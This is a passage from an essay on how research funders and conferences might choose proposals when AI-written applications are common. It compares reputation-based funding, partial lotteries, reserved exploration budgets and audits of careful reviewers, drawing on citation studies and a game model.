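Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer trust the writing may fall back on the authors' reputations. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of RoRI recommend that funders deliberately put less weight on the written proposal and more on the team's record, with AI helping to compare candidates, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). A record is harder to fake than a proposal, but RoRI acknowledges that this approach could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded and disadvantage early-career researchers and emerging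 fields, where much speculative work starts.

### Lotteries among good proposals

If reviewers cannot reliably rank the best proposals, a funder can draw lots among them. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) lists the Swiss National Science Foundation, the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that have adopted partial lotteries. These funders typically support the top group outright, reject the bottom group and draw lots among the rest. One common reason for using a lottery is to save panels from arguing over tiny differences. Supporters also hope lotteries will encourage riskier research.

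A lottery can protect a speculative project from the effect of a small deduction. In the Marie Curie example, a draw among all proposals with at least 85 points would give each a chance of roughly 15%, so a project marked down from 98 to 95 for its risk would have the same chance as the others. The lottery would not help a project that reviewers, or a model doing triage, had already scored below 85.

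The line between groups creates a new problem. Goldberg and colleagues found in data from ICLR, NeurIPS and the Swiss funder that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. They propose letting the chance rise in a straight line with the score, and never below 0 or above 1. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, two grants to award and the rule

chance = 2 × score − 0.6,

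the four applicants have chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to the two grants. Small changes now have small effects, but every point counts again. The funder recalculates the 0.6 whenever a score changes, so that the chances still add up to the two grants. A deduction of 0.03 for risk would therefore cost either of the two middle applicants 3 percentage points, which the other one would gain.

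Lotteries also discard whatever information the scores contain. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this on 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2024, comparing ways to choose among them if the conference had had a few more places. The papers with the highest average scores received more citations than a random selection. Wang also tested a rule modelled on the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. The rule picked papers with one unusually high score, after adjusting for the average. With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted that year, these papers ranked 7.75 percentile points lower in citations than those with the best averages, and did about as well as a random draw.

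This probably overstates the downside of a real lottery, because Wang drew from all rejected papers, including the worst, whereas funders usually draw from proposals that have passed a quality check. Citations over a few years may also miss the value of speculative work. A reviewer with only one golden ticket might choose more carefully than the scores suggest.

Munger points out that applicants who see the process as a lottery have a reason to submit as many applications as possible, and that AI has made applications easy to write. A funder would probably have to limit how often each person can apply.

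### Money set aside for exploration

A funder can instead reserve part of its budget for sound but very uncertain projects, so that they compete only with each other. Liu and colleagues propose a similar reserve for conferences, with a lottery to allocate scarce support among projects that pass a quality threshold. The funder's reserve would take money from the lowest-ranked projects that the ordinary competition would have funded, which may be little better than the highest-ranked ones it rejected. Wang cites a case in which NIH's heart, lung and blood institute used temporary stimulus money to fund 165 grants below its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cutoff.

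Applicants would also adapt to a budget reserved for risky projects. They could present ordinary projects as risky, and this might work on a model reviewer, since models gave higher scores to papers that claimed novelty more assertively. Reviewers could still pick the safest projects in the reserved pool, or reject risky work in the main competition because such work now had its own fund.

Renewal rules also affect what applicants propose. If a funder renews only successful projects, applicants will choose safe ones even when the money is meant for exploration. In Wang's reading of the literature, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period, rather than from any change in how reviewers score proposals.

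### Paying for careful review

In the game, the institution can audit some submissions by assigning them to careful reviewers, whose verdict decides the outcome. These audits directly change authors' incentives. If all other submissions get less careful reviews, authors return to exploratory work only when audits cover more than 75% of submissions, which saves little compared with reviewing everything carefully.

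The institution can also reward careful reviewers. In the game, a permanent reward works if it exceeds 0.2, the largest advantage that low-effort review can have. A temporary reward can also work if it lasts until the new habits sustain themselves. When 80% of authors were initially acceptance-oriented and 80% of reviews were low-effort, a reward of 0.3 had to last for 43 units of time to prevent a return to the old habits. These units do not correspond to months or years.

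The share of submissions that must be audited depends heavily on the illustrative inputs. If cheap review treated both kinds of work equally, only a little more than half would need an audit. If careful reviewers did not favour exploratory work, audits would not bring authors back to it, however many were done. Experts who mark down unfamiliar ideas would catch more errors than cheap review, but they would give authors no reason to take risks.
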